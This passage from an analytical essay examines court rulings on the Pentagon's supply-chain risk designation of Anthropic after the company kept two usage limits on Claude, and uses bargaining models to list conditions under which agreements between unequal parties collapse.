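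Anthropic replied that the law covered only malicious suppliers and that the Pentagon had not accused it of malice. It also denied that an immediate designation was the only reasonable option. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

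Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao sided with the Pentagon. They held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trained Claude could restrict military operations even if the company had no access to the delivered model. They accepted that the Pentagon had not followed required procedures before the designation but considered the error harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

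The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The San Francisco court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech. The appeals court found that the order under Section 4713 resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. In November Anthropic was seeking a rehearing, which the government opposed.

### What the courts protected

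The San Francisco court protected Anthropic from one form of punishment, but it did not secure the two limits as terms of a continuing relationship. Judge Lin's March order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products and left it free to switch suppliers by lawful means. A lab can therefore lose its agreement with a dominant actor even if it wins in court.

The running example shows why protection from punishment still matters. Nash's bargaining solution gave the stronger party 7 and the lab 3. If the stronger party can punish the lab for refusing its terms, and this lowers the lab's no-agreement payoff from 1 to −1, the solution gives the stronger party 8 and the lab 2. A court that prevents the punishment restores the lab's bargaining position, but it can't make the stronger party sign.

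Anthropic received only part of even this protection, because the remaining designation affects companies that do business with the Pentagon. Under Section 4713, the Pentagon can direct contractors to exclude Anthropic from their military work. According to A&O Shearman, contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clause must report any prohibited use within three business days and submit a plan to address it within ten. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

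These rules do not ban contractors from using Claude in unrelated civilian work. In the San Francisco case, the government confirmed that it would not terminate contractors for doing so. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create legal risks for businesses that rely on Anthropic. A cautious contractor may drop Claude altogether to avoid separating its military and civilian work.

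The ruling could also weaken other labs. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government may be able to use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A lab negotiating similar limits now has to consider that it could lose more than the contract if it refuses a term.

The Pentagon still has a serious argument. A military has good reason to avoid depending on software that may refuse a lawful order, and a customer can normally change supplier when it dislikes the terms. The Pentagon also made its demand openly, so this was a failed renegotiation rather than a secret breach of the limits. It is harder to say whether a government should be able to tell its contractors to avoid a supplier because the government and that supplier could not agree.

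The Pentagon also had other suppliers, including Google, which signed an agreement on the broader terms in April. This fits the view that a stronger party keeps to a weaker party's limits only while it needs that party. But the Pentagon designated Anthropic before signing with Google, and its deadline for ending the use of Claude was nearly seven months after the designation. It may have still needed Claude quite badly when the talks failed, and been willing to replace it anyway. Political hostility may explain as much of the outcome as the availability of other suppliers.

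### Conditions for collapse

An agreement between unequal parties is at serious risk in any of these situations:

- **Power shifts too quickly.** In Powell's model, bargaining breaks down when one party's power grows in a single period by more than the two save by staying together.
- **The stronger party expects to become independent.** In the running example with a discount factor of 0.9, it breaks the agreement if it has more than about a 17 per cent chance per period of no longer needing the lab.
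- **Both sides know which period is the last.** Cooperation then unravels from the end unless something else, such as a deposit, is at stake in the final period.
- **The weaker party hands over too much at once.** Foreign investors became vulnerable once they had built mines and factories that they could not move.
- **The weaker party has used up its punishments.** Sri Lanka nationalised more oil facilities after it had already lost American aid.
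- **One side sees the other abandon safety.** In the human race experiment, unsafe choices often followed an opponent's unsafe choice, while the evidence that falling behind had a separate effect was weak.
- **The stronger party can punish a refusal to change the terms.** The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company kept its two limits, and the appeals court allowed it.
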